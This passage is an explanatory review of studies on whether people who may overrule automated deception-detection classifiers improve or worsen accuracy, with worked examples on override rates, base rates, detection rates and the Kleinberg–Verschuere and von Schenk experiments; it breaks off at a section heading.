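# Does human correction of automated classifications improve or worsen accuracy? Evidence from deception-detection studies

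## How lie-detection classifiers are scored and how people change their output

Lie-detection classifiers are programs that read a statement and label it truthful or deceptive. Researchers have tried them on hotel reviews, police reports and people's accounts of their plans, and hope to use them at borders and airports, where officials must screen large numbers of travellers. The programs make many mistakes, though usually fewer than people make on the same kind of task. Law and official policy still tend to leave the final decision to a person, who may change the label. This is called human-in-the-loop review. Several research groups have measured its effect on accuracy, the share of statements that end up with the right label.

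In the main experiments, people who saw a machine's verdict often judged better than people who did not, but seldom better than the machine alone. Whether human correction improves accuracy therefore depends partly on the comparison. Human and machine together may beat the person working alone (a gain over the human) without beating whichever of the two does better alone (a gain over the best). Outside lie detection, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly reports that lay people and public servants tend to override algorithms with bad results. Lie detection adds a complication, because accepting a label can mean accusing somebody. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which people distrusted the program more when its accusations were more certain, and so lowered its accuracy.

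### From a statement to a label

A text classifier learns from statements that researchers know to be true or false, usually because they told some writers to be honest and others to lie. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, gathered 1,640 written answers about what people planned to do in the coming week; the liars had to pass off a stranger's plan as their own. Software turns each answer into numbers, such as the frequency of nouns or verbs. One common tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, sorts words into 93 categories and counts them. A learning algorithm then finds the combination of these numbers that best separates the lies from the truths.

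Given many features and few statements, the algorithm will nearly always find some accident of wording that separates truth from deception in those statements but is useless on new ones. Kleinberg and Verschuere therefore trained their classifier on 1,313 statements and scored it on 327 others. When statements are scarce, researchers use cross-validation instead. They split the statements into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test.

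Testing a method on the same statements used to build it can substantially inflate its measured accuracy. Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that 81% of recent psychology-and-law studies with an accuracy figure had done this. In their simulation, 19 indicators unrelated to lying, measured on 40 people, could appear to sort liars from truth-tellers with up to 84% accuracy. At the sample sizes usual in the field, the inflation averaged 12 percentage points. They also reanalysed real data on Scientific Content Analysis, a method popular with investigators, and found that its accuracy fell from 62% to 51% with cross-validation. For automated text analysis, Kleinberg and Verschuere put the range of reported accuracy at 64% to 80%.

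The trained program outputs a class probability, a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be deceptive. A cut-off, commonly 0.5, turns the score into a label. With that cut-off, statements scoring 0.51 and 0.97 both get the label "deceptive", so a person who sees only the label cannot tell how close the score was to the cut-off.

Someone has to choose the cut-off, and when the scores of lies and truths overlap heavily, any choice will miss many lies, misclassify many true statements, or both. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, give figures for criteria-based content analysis, a checklist that human experts apply to testimony. A cut-off that catches 95% of lies would also misclassify 75% of true statements as lies, and reducing that error to 1% would mean catching fewer than 9% of lies.

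### Scoring the labels

Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 statements, half of them lies, with this result:

| | Labelled deceptive | Labelled truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 375 | 125 | 500 |
| Truths | 175 | 325 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 375 plus 325 out of 1,000, or 70%. The lie detection rate (also called the true positive rate or sensitivity) is the share of lies labelled deceptive, here 375 of 500, or 75%. The truth detection rate (true negative rate or specificity) is the share of truths labelled truthful, here 325 of 500, or 65%. Both rates are needed because, with equal numbers of lies and truths, a classifier could be 70% accurate and still miss more than half the lies or label more than half the truths deceptive.

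All three figures change when the cut-off moves, but the AUC (area under the ROC curve) does not. The ROC curve plots the lie detection rate against the share of truths wrongly labelled deceptive at every cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three truths score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in seven of the nine lie-truth pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

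Accuracy also depends on the base rate of lies, the share of statements in a setting that are deceptive. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, but few real settings have that balance. If only 40 of 1,000 statements were lies and the classifier from the table kept the same two detection rates, it would catch 30 of the 40 lies and wrongly flag 336 of the 960 truths. More than nine in ten of the statements it flagged would be true. Labeling every statement "truthful" would be 96% accurate but would catch no lies.

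### How well people do unaided

The people who might correct such a program are not good at detecting lies themselves. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, and it is still the source of the standard estimate that people are right 54% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They correctly classify 61% of truths and 47% of lies. These judges had no training or aids and made immediate decisions about strangers. Average accuracy across 292 groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but results varied widely only among studies with few judgments, and those with thousands were close to the mean. Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional exceptional result to chance. People who read a transcript did about as well as people who could hear the speaker, but those who watched silent video did worse.

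Experience improves accuracy little, if at all. In 19 studies that gave the same material to experts (police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and the like) and to others, the experts did no better. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies and also found no significant relation between people's confidence and their accuracy. This matters for overrides because a person deciding whether to reverse a label often has little to go on besides confidence. However, *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, a meta-analysis of adults who judged children's statements, found a slight advantage for professionals and a small positive link between confidence and accuracy, with overall accuracy again at 54%.

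Researchers disagree about why people detect lies so poorly. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) sets out two possible explanations: people rely on the wrong signs, or there are hardly any signs worth relying on. The communication researcher Timothy Levine favours the second. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), he points out that people rely more on the more informative signs, but that even those carry very little information.

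The gap between 61% and 47% reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements truthful more often than the evidence warrants. Judges in Bond and DePaulo's data called about 56% of statements truthful, although in most of the studies half were lies. Levine's truth-default theory attributes this bias to a habit of ordinary conversation, in which people don't consider that a statement might be false until something prompts them to. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* and elsewhere, Levine regards the habit as sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication could hardly work without it. But it also means that people who haven't been prompted to think about deception catch almost no lies. Levine's favourite example is that participants in psychology experiments almost never suspect a research assistant who poses as a fellow participant.

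In a lie-detection experiment, asking people whether someone is lying prompts them to consider deception, so they catch some lies, but they still lean toward believing what they hear. Suspicious people catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and Levine reports that these effects cancel out in overall accuracy.

In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, which holds that people make the best use they can of whatever information is available. The two theories predict much the same behaviour in many situations. Both presumably imply that people should be more inclined to judge a statement a lie if a machine has labelled it one, because the label would be another piece of information on the adaptive account and a trigger for suspicion on truth-default theory.

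### Ways for a person to intervene

Under free override, the person sees the classifier's output and may change it to anything. Kleinberg and Verschuere showed the output as the starting position of a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), which people could move anywhere. An override is a human decision that replaces the classifier's label with the opposite one, so only a move across the cut-off counts. Dragging the slider from 80 to 60, for example, changes the score but not the label.

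Under limited adjustment, people can move the slider only within a set range. In the same study, a second group could move it by at most ten points in either direction, so they could lower a score of 72 no further than 62. They could therefore change the label only on statements that the classifier had scored near the cut-off.

In a third design, people review only the uncertain cases, such as those with a class probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and the machine decides the rest. Online content moderation sometimes works this way, whereas in medical diagnosis a practitioner may review every case. This design is meant to focus human attention on the cases the program is most likely to get wrong.

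Finally, the program may only advise. The person makes the decision and treats the program's label as one input, which they may see before or after forming a first opinion. This arrangement may differ greatly from free override in legal and psychological terms, but the scoring is almost the same because any final label that differs from the program's counts as a reversal.

### When overrides help

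With only two labels, reversing a wrong one always makes it right, and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. The effect on accuracy is therefore easy to work out. Let *r* be the share of all labels that the person reverses, and let *w* be the share of overrides that were right, meaning the fraction of the reversed labels that the classifier had got wrong. A share *rw* of all statements moves from wrong to right, and a share *r*(1 − *w*) moves from right to wrong. Hence:

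change in accuracy = *rw* − *r*(1 − *w*) = *r*(2*w* − 1)

Overrides raise accuracy only if *w* exceeds one half. How often people override affects the size of the gain or loss but not its direction.

The classifier in the table gets 700 of its 1,000 labels right. If a person reverses 200 of the 1,000 labels, *r* is 0.2. If 120 of those reversals are right, *w* is 0.6, and accuracy rises to 74% because the person corrects 120 labels and makes 80 wrong. If the person picks the 200 labels at random, about 60 reversals will be right, because the classifier errs on 30% of statements, and accuracy falls to about 62%. A person who makes 90 right reversals finds errors more often than chance, but *w* is only 0.45 and accuracy still falls to 68%.

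Being better than random is therefore not enough, and the more accurate the classifier, the better people must be at telling its wrong labels from its right ones. To break even against a program that is right 70% of the time, they must be 7/3 (about 2.3) times as likely to reverse a wrong label as a right one. Against a program that is right 90% of the time, they must be nine times as likely. Child-welfare call workers showed some of this ability in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), where they were more likely to override a risk score when it was badly miscalculated.

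Suppose a person ignores the label and judges at the usual 54% accuracy, with errors that are independent of the classifier's. On average, the person will disagree with the classifier on about 484 of the 1,000 statements and be right about 162 of those. *w* is then roughly one third, barely above the value for a blind choice, and accuracy falls by 16 points to the person's own level of 54%.

Truth bias in a reviewer tends to raise the truth detection rate and lower the lie detection rate. Suppose that a reviewer reverses 220 of the 550 "deceptive" labels at random and never changes a "truthful" one. On average, this clears 70 honest statements and 150 lies. The truth detection rate rises from 65% to 79%, but the lie detection rate falls from 75% to 45% and accuracy falls to 62%. The review would look successful if it were judged only by its results for honest speakers.

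The same habit raises accuracy when lies are rare. In the setting with 40 lies in 1,000 statements, 336 of the program's 366 accusations are false, so a reviewer who reversed every accusation would be right about 92% of them. But the reviewer would also reverse the 30 accusations that correctly identified lies. A figure for *w* therefore means little without the base rate and both detection rates.

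Near the cut-off, where classifications are least certain, a well-calibrated program errs on almost half the statements. Reversing classifications at random there barely lowers accuracy, and a reviewer with even slight insight could raise *w* above one half. The possible gain is also limited, because the reviewer reviews only part of the material.

A reviewer is most likely to reach that level with information that the program lacks. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who claims to plan on taking the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. A reader who knows London would notice the error at once, but a count of word categories would not reveal it. Levine argues that people detect lies much better when they can check facts, weigh motives and draw on what they already know. Bond and DePaulo note that outside the laboratory, people mostly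 discover lies through physical evidence or third parties, often weeks or months later. In the usual experiment, judges must decide on the spot whether a stranger's statement is true, with no means of checking it.

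## Free overruling and limited adjustment of a text classifier

Kleinberg and Verschuere hoped that readers would catch errors like the Stansted one, which word counts miss, and that people and the program together would be more accurate than either alone. But accuracy fell from 69% to about 50% when people could change the program's score freely. When they could change it by no more than ten points, accuracy was 67%, roughly the same as the program alone.

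### The liars, the classifier and the judges

Kleinberg and Verschuere recruited the writers through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each writer named the most significant thing they planned to do outside work in the next seven days, such as attending a brother's wedding. It had to be a specific event with a clear start and end. Honest writers then answered two questions about it. They had to describe it as specifically as possible, then give information that would reassure a reader they were telling the truth. Writers in the deceptive group first saw three activities that honest writers had entered, and marked the ones that did not apply to them. The software picked one of the marked activities at random, and the writer had to answer the same two questions as if the plan were their own.

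Because of this arrangement, the lies and the truths cover the same topics. If the liars had invented their own plans, a classifier might have learned that liars often chose parties, for example, and scored well without detecting any signs of lying.

*Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) reprints two answers about going swimming with a daughter. The honest parent describes a weekly class where a 16-month-old learns to blow bubbles and use floats. The liar plans to take an eight-year-old early on Saturday, when the pool is quiet, because the girl is already up watching cartoons by then and will have swimming lessons at her new school in September. The second answer is plausible throughout and has plenty of the incidental detail that readers tend to take as a sign of honesty.

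Of the 2,027 people who wrote a statement, Kleinberg and Verschuere dropped 345 whose answers were missing or shorter than 15 words, 29 who failed a check on their instructions, and 13 whose two answers were too similar. That left 783 truthful and 857 deceptive statements. The first answer averaged 53 words. The writers knew that human experts and an automated system would assess them, and on average they rated their motivation to be convincing at 8.45 out of 10.

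The classifier was a random forest, a standard method much older than today's language models. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the word-category counts, such as whether more than a certain share of the words refer to time. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the training statements, and the class probability reflects the trees' votes. A second version, which used the frequencies of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech instead, was right only 64% of the time, so the judges worked with the first version's scores.

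Another 586 people each judged five of the held-out statements, and about three judges read each statement in every condition. (Kleinberg and Verschuere used 325 of the 327 held-out statements to make this allocation work.) The judges knew that some writers had fabricated their plans. They saw only the first of each writer's two answers, not the information the writer had offered as reassurance. They received a basic fee of £1.25, plus 25 pence for each correct judgment.

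In the first group, 207 people judged alone, with the slider starting at the neutral midpoint of 50. For the 177 people in the free-overruling group and the 202 in the limited-adjustment group, it started at the classifier's score. These judges were told that the starting position came from an artificial intelligence program trained on some statements, but not how often the program was right.

Kleinberg and Verschuere averaged each statement's ratings and counted the statement as deceptive if the average exceeded 52, because about 52% of the statements were lies. The figures therefore describe the pooled opinion of about three people, whereas a border officer would normally decide alone. Pooling usually cancels out some individual error, so it is unlikely to have made the judges look worse than they were.

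### What happened to accuracy

| | Accuracy | AUC | Lie detection rate | Truth detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 0.75 | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 0.52 | 24% | 78% |
| Free overruling | 51% | 0.49 | 25% | 76% |
| Adjustment within ten points | 67% | 0.74 | 60% | 74% |

The 95% confidence interval is 45% to 58% for free overruling and 63% to 74% for the classifier, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Limited adjustment, with an interval of 62% to 72%, does not differ significantly from the classifier.

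People who started from the classifier's score and could freely overrule it came within two points of people who never saw the score, both in accuracy and in the two detection rates (second and third rows). Their accuracy was one point higher than that of people judging alone and 18 points lower than the classifier's.

Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest truth bias as the explanation. In most cases the judges moved the slider towards "truthful", for lies as well as truths. The truth detection rate rose from the classifier's 60% to 76%, while the lie detection rate fell from 76% to 25%.

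Truth bias can explain only part of this. If every judge had lowered every score by the same 15 points, the effect would have been the same as raising the cut-off, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.75. The actual AUC was 0.49, so the final ratings were no better than chance at ranking lies above truths.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. If the classifier's scores for lies and for truths follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.75, a cut-off that recognises 60% of truths should catch about 76% of lies, which matches the classifier's results. A cut-off that recognises 76% of truths, as the judges did, should still catch about 60% of lies, but the judges caught 25%. Leniency therefore explains about 16 points of the 51-point fall in the lie detection rate. The other 35 come from losing the information in the classifier's ranking.

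Kleinberg and Verschuere also found that judges with full control moved deceptive statements almost twice as far towards "truthful" as they moved truthful ones. People who started from the midpoint moved both kinds equally. A possible explanation is that the classifier gave lies higher scores on average, so their sliders started closer to the deceptive end. If judges put the slider where they would have put it anyway, they would have moved it further for lies, even without being more inclined to believe them.

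People who saw the classifier's scores appear to have replaced its labels with their own. They agreed with the classifier on 46.8% of the statements, compared with 47.1% for people who had not seen the scores. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of "deceptive" and "truthful" would agree on roughly 46%.

Limited adjustment, by contrast, left the AUC at 0.74, because nobody could move a score far enough to change the ranking much. People again leaned towards "truthful", and the lie detection rate fell to 60% while the truth detection rate rose to 74%. This had much the same effect as raising the classifier's cut-off. On the same bell-curve assumption, a higher cut-off alone could have given a truth detection rate of 74% with a lie detection rate of about 62%.

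Accuracy fell to chance level only under free overruling, but later summaries tend to merge the two conditions. Brennen and Magnussen, for example, write that performance went to chance level when people could adjust or overrule the machine's decision. The 67% accuracy under limited adjustment isn't evidence of human skill, though, because the tighter the limit, the closer the result must be to the classifier's own.

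### Counting the reversals

Kleinberg and Verschuere also report how often the people and the classifier were right about the same statements, so the override rule can be applied directly.

| | Free overruling | Adjustment within ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right, label kept | 101 | 193 |
| Classifier right, label reversed | 114 | 28 |
| Classifier wrong, label reversed | 51 | 23 |
| Classifier wrong, label kept | 44 | 77 |
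| Total | 310 | 321 |

Under free overruling, people reversed 165 of 310 labels. Of those reversals, 51 were right, so *w* is 51/165, or 31%. The classifier was wrong on 95 of the 310 statements, also 31%, so reversing 165 labels at random would on average have produced about 51 right reversals too. People reversed 54% of the wrong labels and 53% of the right ones. To match the classifier's accuracy, they would have had to reverse wrong labels at about 2.3 times the rate of right ones.

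With *r* = 165/310 and *w* = 51/165, the formula *r*(2*w* − 1) gives a change of −63/310, a loss of 20 points.

Under limited adjustment, people reversed 51 labels, and 23 of those reversals were right, so *w* is 45%. The net loss was five of 321 statements, or 1.6 percentage points. If three of the wrong reversals had been right, people would have slightly improved accuracy. A split of 28 wrong to 23 right could easily arise by chance, whereas 114 to 51 is far too lopsided for that.

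The rise from 31% to 45% is more likely to have occurred because the limit confined people to statements on which the classifier was often wrong than because it made them more discerning. The classifier erred on 38% of statements scored within ten points of its cut-off and 44% of those within five points, so reversing its classifications there at random would have been right nearly as often. Some of the 51 reversals may not be human decisions. The classifier's cut-off was 50 and the one for human ratings was 52, so a statement with a score of 51 changed from "deceptive" to "truthful" even if every judge left the slider alone.

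The counts come from the 2020 preprint, which has some inconsistencies. For free overruling, the counts show 152 correct labels out of 310, or 49%, but the main results show 51%. The counts also cover only 310 of the 325 statements, although the preprint mentions just three exclusions, for ratings of exactly 52. Perhaps some statements received no rating because this group was the smallest of the three. The two-point difference in accuracy doesn't affect the argument.

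The other inconsistency, in the limited-adjustment results, could have mattered more. The preprint prints 7.17% beside the count of 28 and 8.72% beside the count of 23, but 28 out of 321 is 8.72% and 23 is 7.17%, so either the percentages or the counts are swapped. If the counts were swapped, people would have made 28 right reversals and 23 wrong ones, slightly improving accuracy. However, with the counts as printed, the classifier is right on 221 statements (69%) and the adjusted scores on 216 (67%), exactly as reported, so the percentages must be swapped. The abstract of the journal version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), repeats the 69% and the fall to chance level but gives no exact figure for either human condition. Anyone can check the counts against the public data.

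### Leaving people only the uncertain cases

To test whether people should decide the cases on which the classifier is unsure, Kleinberg and Verschuere looked separately at statements with a class probability near 0.5.

| Class probability | Statements | Classifier alone | People alone | Free overruling | Limited adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 27 | 50% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
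| 0.45 to 0.55 | 101 | 56% | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 180 | 62% | 53% | 55% | 59% |

The 60% in the first row is the only encouraging result. It is based on at most 27 statements, with a confidence interval of 39% to 79%, and the advantage over the classifier amounts to two or three statements. In the two wider bands, free overruling was seven points less accurate than the classifier. If people had decided only the statements in one of these bands and the classifier had decided the rest, overall accuracy would have risen by about one point with the narrowest band and fallen by about two or four points with the others.

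Kleinberg and Verschuere conclude that people added nothing on the uncertain cases, but they tested this on a subset of the same judgments. Nobody told the judges that these cases were difficult or gave them more time or material for them. A real system that referred doubtful cases to a person would presumably do at least one of these things.

Roughly four fifths of the total loss in accuracy under free overruling came from statements about which the classifier was surer. Of the 325 statements, 180 had scores between 0.40 and 0.60. The classifier must have been right on about 78% of the other 145 to reach 69% overall. The same arithmetic for free overruling gives an accuracy of between 42% and 46% on those 145, allowing for rounding and for the inconsistency between 49% and 51%. Restricting people to uncertain cases would therefore have prevented most of the harm, but it would not have produced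 any meaningful benefit.

### When lies are rare

At an airport, far fewer than half the statements would be lies. Free overruling would compare better with the classifier there, because people who were free to overrule the classifier recognised more of the truths than it did alone.

The calculation uses a formula that Levine and the communication researcher Hee Sun Park proposed in 2001. Overall accuracy equals the lie detection rate times the share of lies, plus the truth detection rate times the share of truths. If *p* is the base rate of lies, then:

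accuracy of the classifier = 0.76*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) = 0.60 + 0.16*p*

accuracy under free overruling = 0.25*p* + 0.76(1 − *p*) = 0.76 − 0.51*p*

Free overruling and the classifier are equally accurate when *p*, the proportion of statements that are lies, is 0.16/0.67, or about 24%. Below that, free overruling is more accurate. If 10% of statements were lies, its accuracy would be 71% against the classifier's 62%, which would seem to reverse the finding that human overruling lowers accuracy.

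This assumes that the two detection rates stay the same when the mix changes, which has some support in ordinary lie detection. Levine, Clare and colleagues, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, and accuracy rose linearly with that share, as the formula predicts. Kleinberg and Verschuere did not vary the mix, and people might use a classifier's score differently if they knew that nearly everybody was honest.

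But even if the assumption holds, free overruling is never the most accurate option once a policy of accusing nobody is included in the comparison. That policy has an accuracy of 1 − *p*, or 90% when 10% of statements are lies. It is more accurate than free overruling when fewer than about 49% of statements are lies, and more accurate than the classifier when fewer than about 34% are. When lies are rare enough, free overruling is more accurate than the classifier because it accuses fewer people, but at those base rates accusing nobody is more accurate still.

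Limited adjustment does better, and would be the most accurate option when about 30% to 47% of statements are lies. But its AUC is no higher than the classifier's, so a suitable change to the classifier's cut-off should do about as well without any judges.

Trained classifiers also often do worse than a rule that always picks the larger class. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined 3,653 classification models from 97 datasets. Where 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy, compared with the 90% that rule would have scored.

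Accuracy is clearly the wrong measure here, since the point of screening is to find the few who lie. A more useful question is how many of the accusations are correct. Suppose that 10,000 travellers each write a statement and 1% of them lie:

| | Liars accused (of 100) | Honest people accused (of 9,900) | Correct accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76 | 3,960 | 1.9% |
| Free overruling | 25 | 2,376 | 1.0% |
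| Adjustment within ten points | 60 | 2,574 | 2.3% |

Accusing travellers at random would also be correct 1% of the time, so an accusation made under free overruling carries almost no information. The classifier's accusations are correct nearly twice as often as random ones, but it still accuses 52 honest people for every liar.

Dismissing some of the classifier's accusations at random would spare as many honest travellers as the judges did (1,584) and miss fewer liars. If an official dismissed 40% of the classifier's 4,036 accusations at random, 2,376 honest people would remain accused, the same number as under free overruling. About 46 liars would also remain accused, compared with 25 under free overruling.

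Even with better detection rates, many accusations would be false. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) examines iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project intended to detect lies from travellers' facial movements, with pilots at Hungarian, Greek and Latvian land borders. Its developers reported that it recognised 74% of lies and 76% of truths in data from 32 people playing assigned roles. Even if those rates held at the border, only about 14% of its accusations would be correct if one traveller in twenty lied. Brennen and Magnussen note that a program more than 90% accurate would still produce many false positives for somebody to check and eliminate, as mass screening for disease does.

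How bad this is depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let a missed lie be *k* times as costly as a false accusation. Moving from the classifier to free overruling misses an additional 51% of the lies and spares an additional 16% of the honest, so it reduces the total cost only if

*k* < (0.16/0.51) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

With 1% lies, this means a missed lie must be less than about 31 times as bad as a false accusation. Moving from free overruling to accusing nobody misses the 25% of lies that were still caught and spares the 24% of honest people who were still accused. This is better if *k* < (0.24/0.25) × (1 − *p*)/*p*, which at 1% is about 95. Since the second limit is always about three times the first, any weighting of the errors that makes free overruling better than the classifier makes accusing nobody better still. So, as with accuracy, free overruling is never the best choice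 at these detection rates, whatever the base rate or the value of *k*.

The classifier on its own is useful only in narrow circumstances. When 1% of statements are lies, using it is better than accusing nobody only if a missed lie does more than 52 times as much harm as a false accusation. That may be true where a flag leads to one more question at the desk and a missed lie might mean a bomb on an aircraft. It is much harder to defend where a flag means refusal of entry. A cut-off chosen for equal numbers of lies and truths would suit neither case, and the obvious first step would be to raise it before recruiting reviewers.

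### What the judges did not have

Kleinberg and Verschuere note several limits of their experiment, most of which concern the information available to the judges. Every statement described a different private plan, so the judges had little chance to use the contextual knowledge that humans were supposed to contribute. Kleinberg and Verschuere recommend repeating the test in a setting that all the judges know well. Until someone does, we can infer little from the result about reviewers who have a case file or can ask questions.

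The judges also received no instruction in how lies differ from truths, because research on lies about future plans had not produced settled advice. The usual tip, that liars give less detail, might have misled them. In this collection, the deceptive answers were slightly longer than the truthful ones, at 54 words against 47. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018), in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, had already found that people lying about their weekend plans mentioned more persons and places than honest people, possibly because they over-prepared.

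The study also gave the judges no reason to trust the classifier. It did not tell them how accurate the classifier was or which words had produced a score. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) later gave its judges an accuracy figure. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest highlighting the passages or linguistic signs behind a verdict. It is unclear whether this would help, since a reason such as "this text uses few words about time" is unlikely to persuade a sceptical reader. Another proposed explanation for the poor result is when people saw the machine's score.

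People can reasonably ignore an unexplained program of unknown quality. But the judges wrongly thought they could do better themselves, and they had no feedback that could have shown them this.

The classifier also predates 2021, and using word counts with a random forest was ordinary even then. Newer methods have done only a little better on these statements. Loconte and colleagues reported in 2023 that an earlier neural network had reached 70.6% accuracy and that their own fine-tuned language model, Google's FLAN-T5, reached 72.3% at best. When they trained the language model on opinions and memories and then tested it on the statements about plans, it classified about 55% correctly. The 2026 meta-analysis likewise found no general improvement from large language models, with a pooled accuracy of 74.4% across the field. A current classifier would probably be a few percentage points more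 accurate, which would make it slightly harder for people to improve on.

A more serious doubt is whether the 69% would hold on unfamiliar material, since the held-out statements came from the same collection, under the same instructions, as the training statements. In the 2018 work on weekend plans, the classifier judged more than 80% of participants correctly at first and about 63% in a second, independent sample. If this classifier's accuracy fell as much on new material, overruling it could reduce accuracy by less.

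The division of labour may have changed more since 2021. Current language models can recognise that the London Underground does not run to Stansted, so noticing an error of that kind no longer takes a human reader.

Finally, the judges had only their fee at stake. They lost 25 pence whether they judged an honest writer to be lying or a dishonest one to be truthful, and the writers never learned how they had been judged.

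## Accusing someone on a machine's advice

In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, calling a writer a liar had no consequences for the writer. Outside the laboratory it usually does, which may be one reason people are slow to accuse. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues therefore attached a fine to every accusation. Judges who automatically saw a classifier's label were right 56% of the time, ten percentage points more than judges who saw no label and ten points less than the classifier alone.

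### What an accusation cost

The writers, 986 people recruited online, each described a leisure plan for the coming days. They then wrote a second, false statement about another participant's plan, assigned much as in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study. One liar wrote about dinner with a sister-in-law, probably at Olive Garden or Outback Steakhouse, with drinks and maybe dessert. The honest writer with the same plan described picking up Taco Bell and making "diamond paintings" at home. After quality checks, 768 writers and 1,536 statements remained.

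The classifier was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Under five-fold cross-validation, it labelled 66.86% of the statements correctly. Unlike most people, it labelled more statements deceptive (64%) than truthful, so it correctly identified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths.

A separate group of 2,040 judges each read one statement, drawn from a set of 510 in which exactly half were lies. They knew about the even split. Each judge received £1.20, plus 50 pence for a correct answer. The instructions appear in an earlier working paper on the same experiment, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023). Judges read there that a writer whom they called a liar would lose £2, whether or not the writer had lied. A judge could therefore take four times as much from a stranger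 as a correct answer was worth. (The writers' own instructions were milder, since an honest writer who was accused still had an even chance of receiving the £2. But the judges didn't know this.)

Chance assigned 510 judges to each of four treatments:

- **No advice.** Judges did not know that a classifier existed.
- **Always shown.** Every judge saw the classifier's label before deciding.
- **Offered for a fee.** Judges could buy the label for 5 pence.
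- **Offered but withheld.** Judges received the same offer, but those who accepted got a refund and a message that the label was unavailable. This group shows how people who want advice judge without it.

Judges in the last three groups read that the program was "moderately" better than the average human. They saw only its label, without an accuracy figure or class probability.

### Better than people, worse than the machine

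| | Accuracy | Statements judged deceptive | Lie detection rate | Truth detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 46.47% | 19.22% | 15.69% | 77.25% |
| Always shown | 56.47% | 30.39% | 36.86% | 76.08% |
| Offered for a fee | 50.78% | 31.76% | 32.55% | 69.02% |
| Offered but withheld | 48.43% | 23.14% | 21.57% | 75.29% |
| Classifier alone | 66.86% | 63.92% | 80.78% | 52.94% |

Only the judges who always saw the label did significantly better than guessing. Part of their ten-point lead over the group without advice may be luck, because that group scored slightly below the 50% that guessing would give. If we include the judges who also had to decide alone because the label was withheld from them, unaided accuracy is 47% and the gain is nine points.

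Nearly all of the gain came from catching more lies. The detection rates that von Schenk and colleagues report imply that judges without advice accused 40 liars and 58 honest writers, so most of their accusations were wrong. Judges who always saw the label accused 94 liars and 61 honest writers, which more than doubled the lie detection rate and cost three more honest people money.

Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, by contrast, gained almost nothing from seeing a classifier's score. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. A plain verdict may be easier to take in than the starting position of a slider, and only the judges in the later experiment read that the program was better than people.

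Some accounts of the experiment make the gain look larger. A University of Würzburg press release, *AI in Lie Detection* (Bartsch, 2024), gives the always-shown group's accuracy as 60.1%. The group's overall accuracy was 56.47%. The press release's figure is close to the share of the group's accusations that were correct, which was 60.65%.

Judges who always saw the classifier's label were ten percentage points less accurate than the classifier because of the labels they reversed. The classifier had labelled 326 of the 510 statements deceptive and 184 truthful. The judges reversed 195 of the "deceptive" labels and 24 of the "truthful" ones, for a total of 219, or 43% of all labels. The classifier was right on 341 statements and the judges on 288, a net loss of 53. For 219 reversals to produce that loss, 83 must have been right and 136 wrong, so *w*, the share of reversals that were right,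 is 83/219, or 38%.

Reversing labels at random would have been right 33% of the time, since the classifier erred on about a third of the statements. A fairer baseline is 36%, because the judges mostly reversed "deceptive" labels, which were wrong more often. The judges' reversals were right two to five points more often than these baselines, which may reflect a little insight into the classifier's errors but could easily be chance. The judges reversed 49% of the wrong labels and 40% of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.2. They needed a ratio of 2 to match the classifier's accuracy.

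The loss is about half of what Kleinberg and Verschuere found under free overruling, where only 31% of the reversals were right.

Reversing so many accusations cut the number of honest writers accused from 120 under the classifier alone to 61, but it also cut the number of liars accused from 206 to 94. Although the judges read every statement, they did no better than if someone had kept every "truthful" label and tossed a coin over each "deceptive" one, which would have left 60 honest writers and 103 liars accused on average.

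### Agreeing with a label and being moved by it

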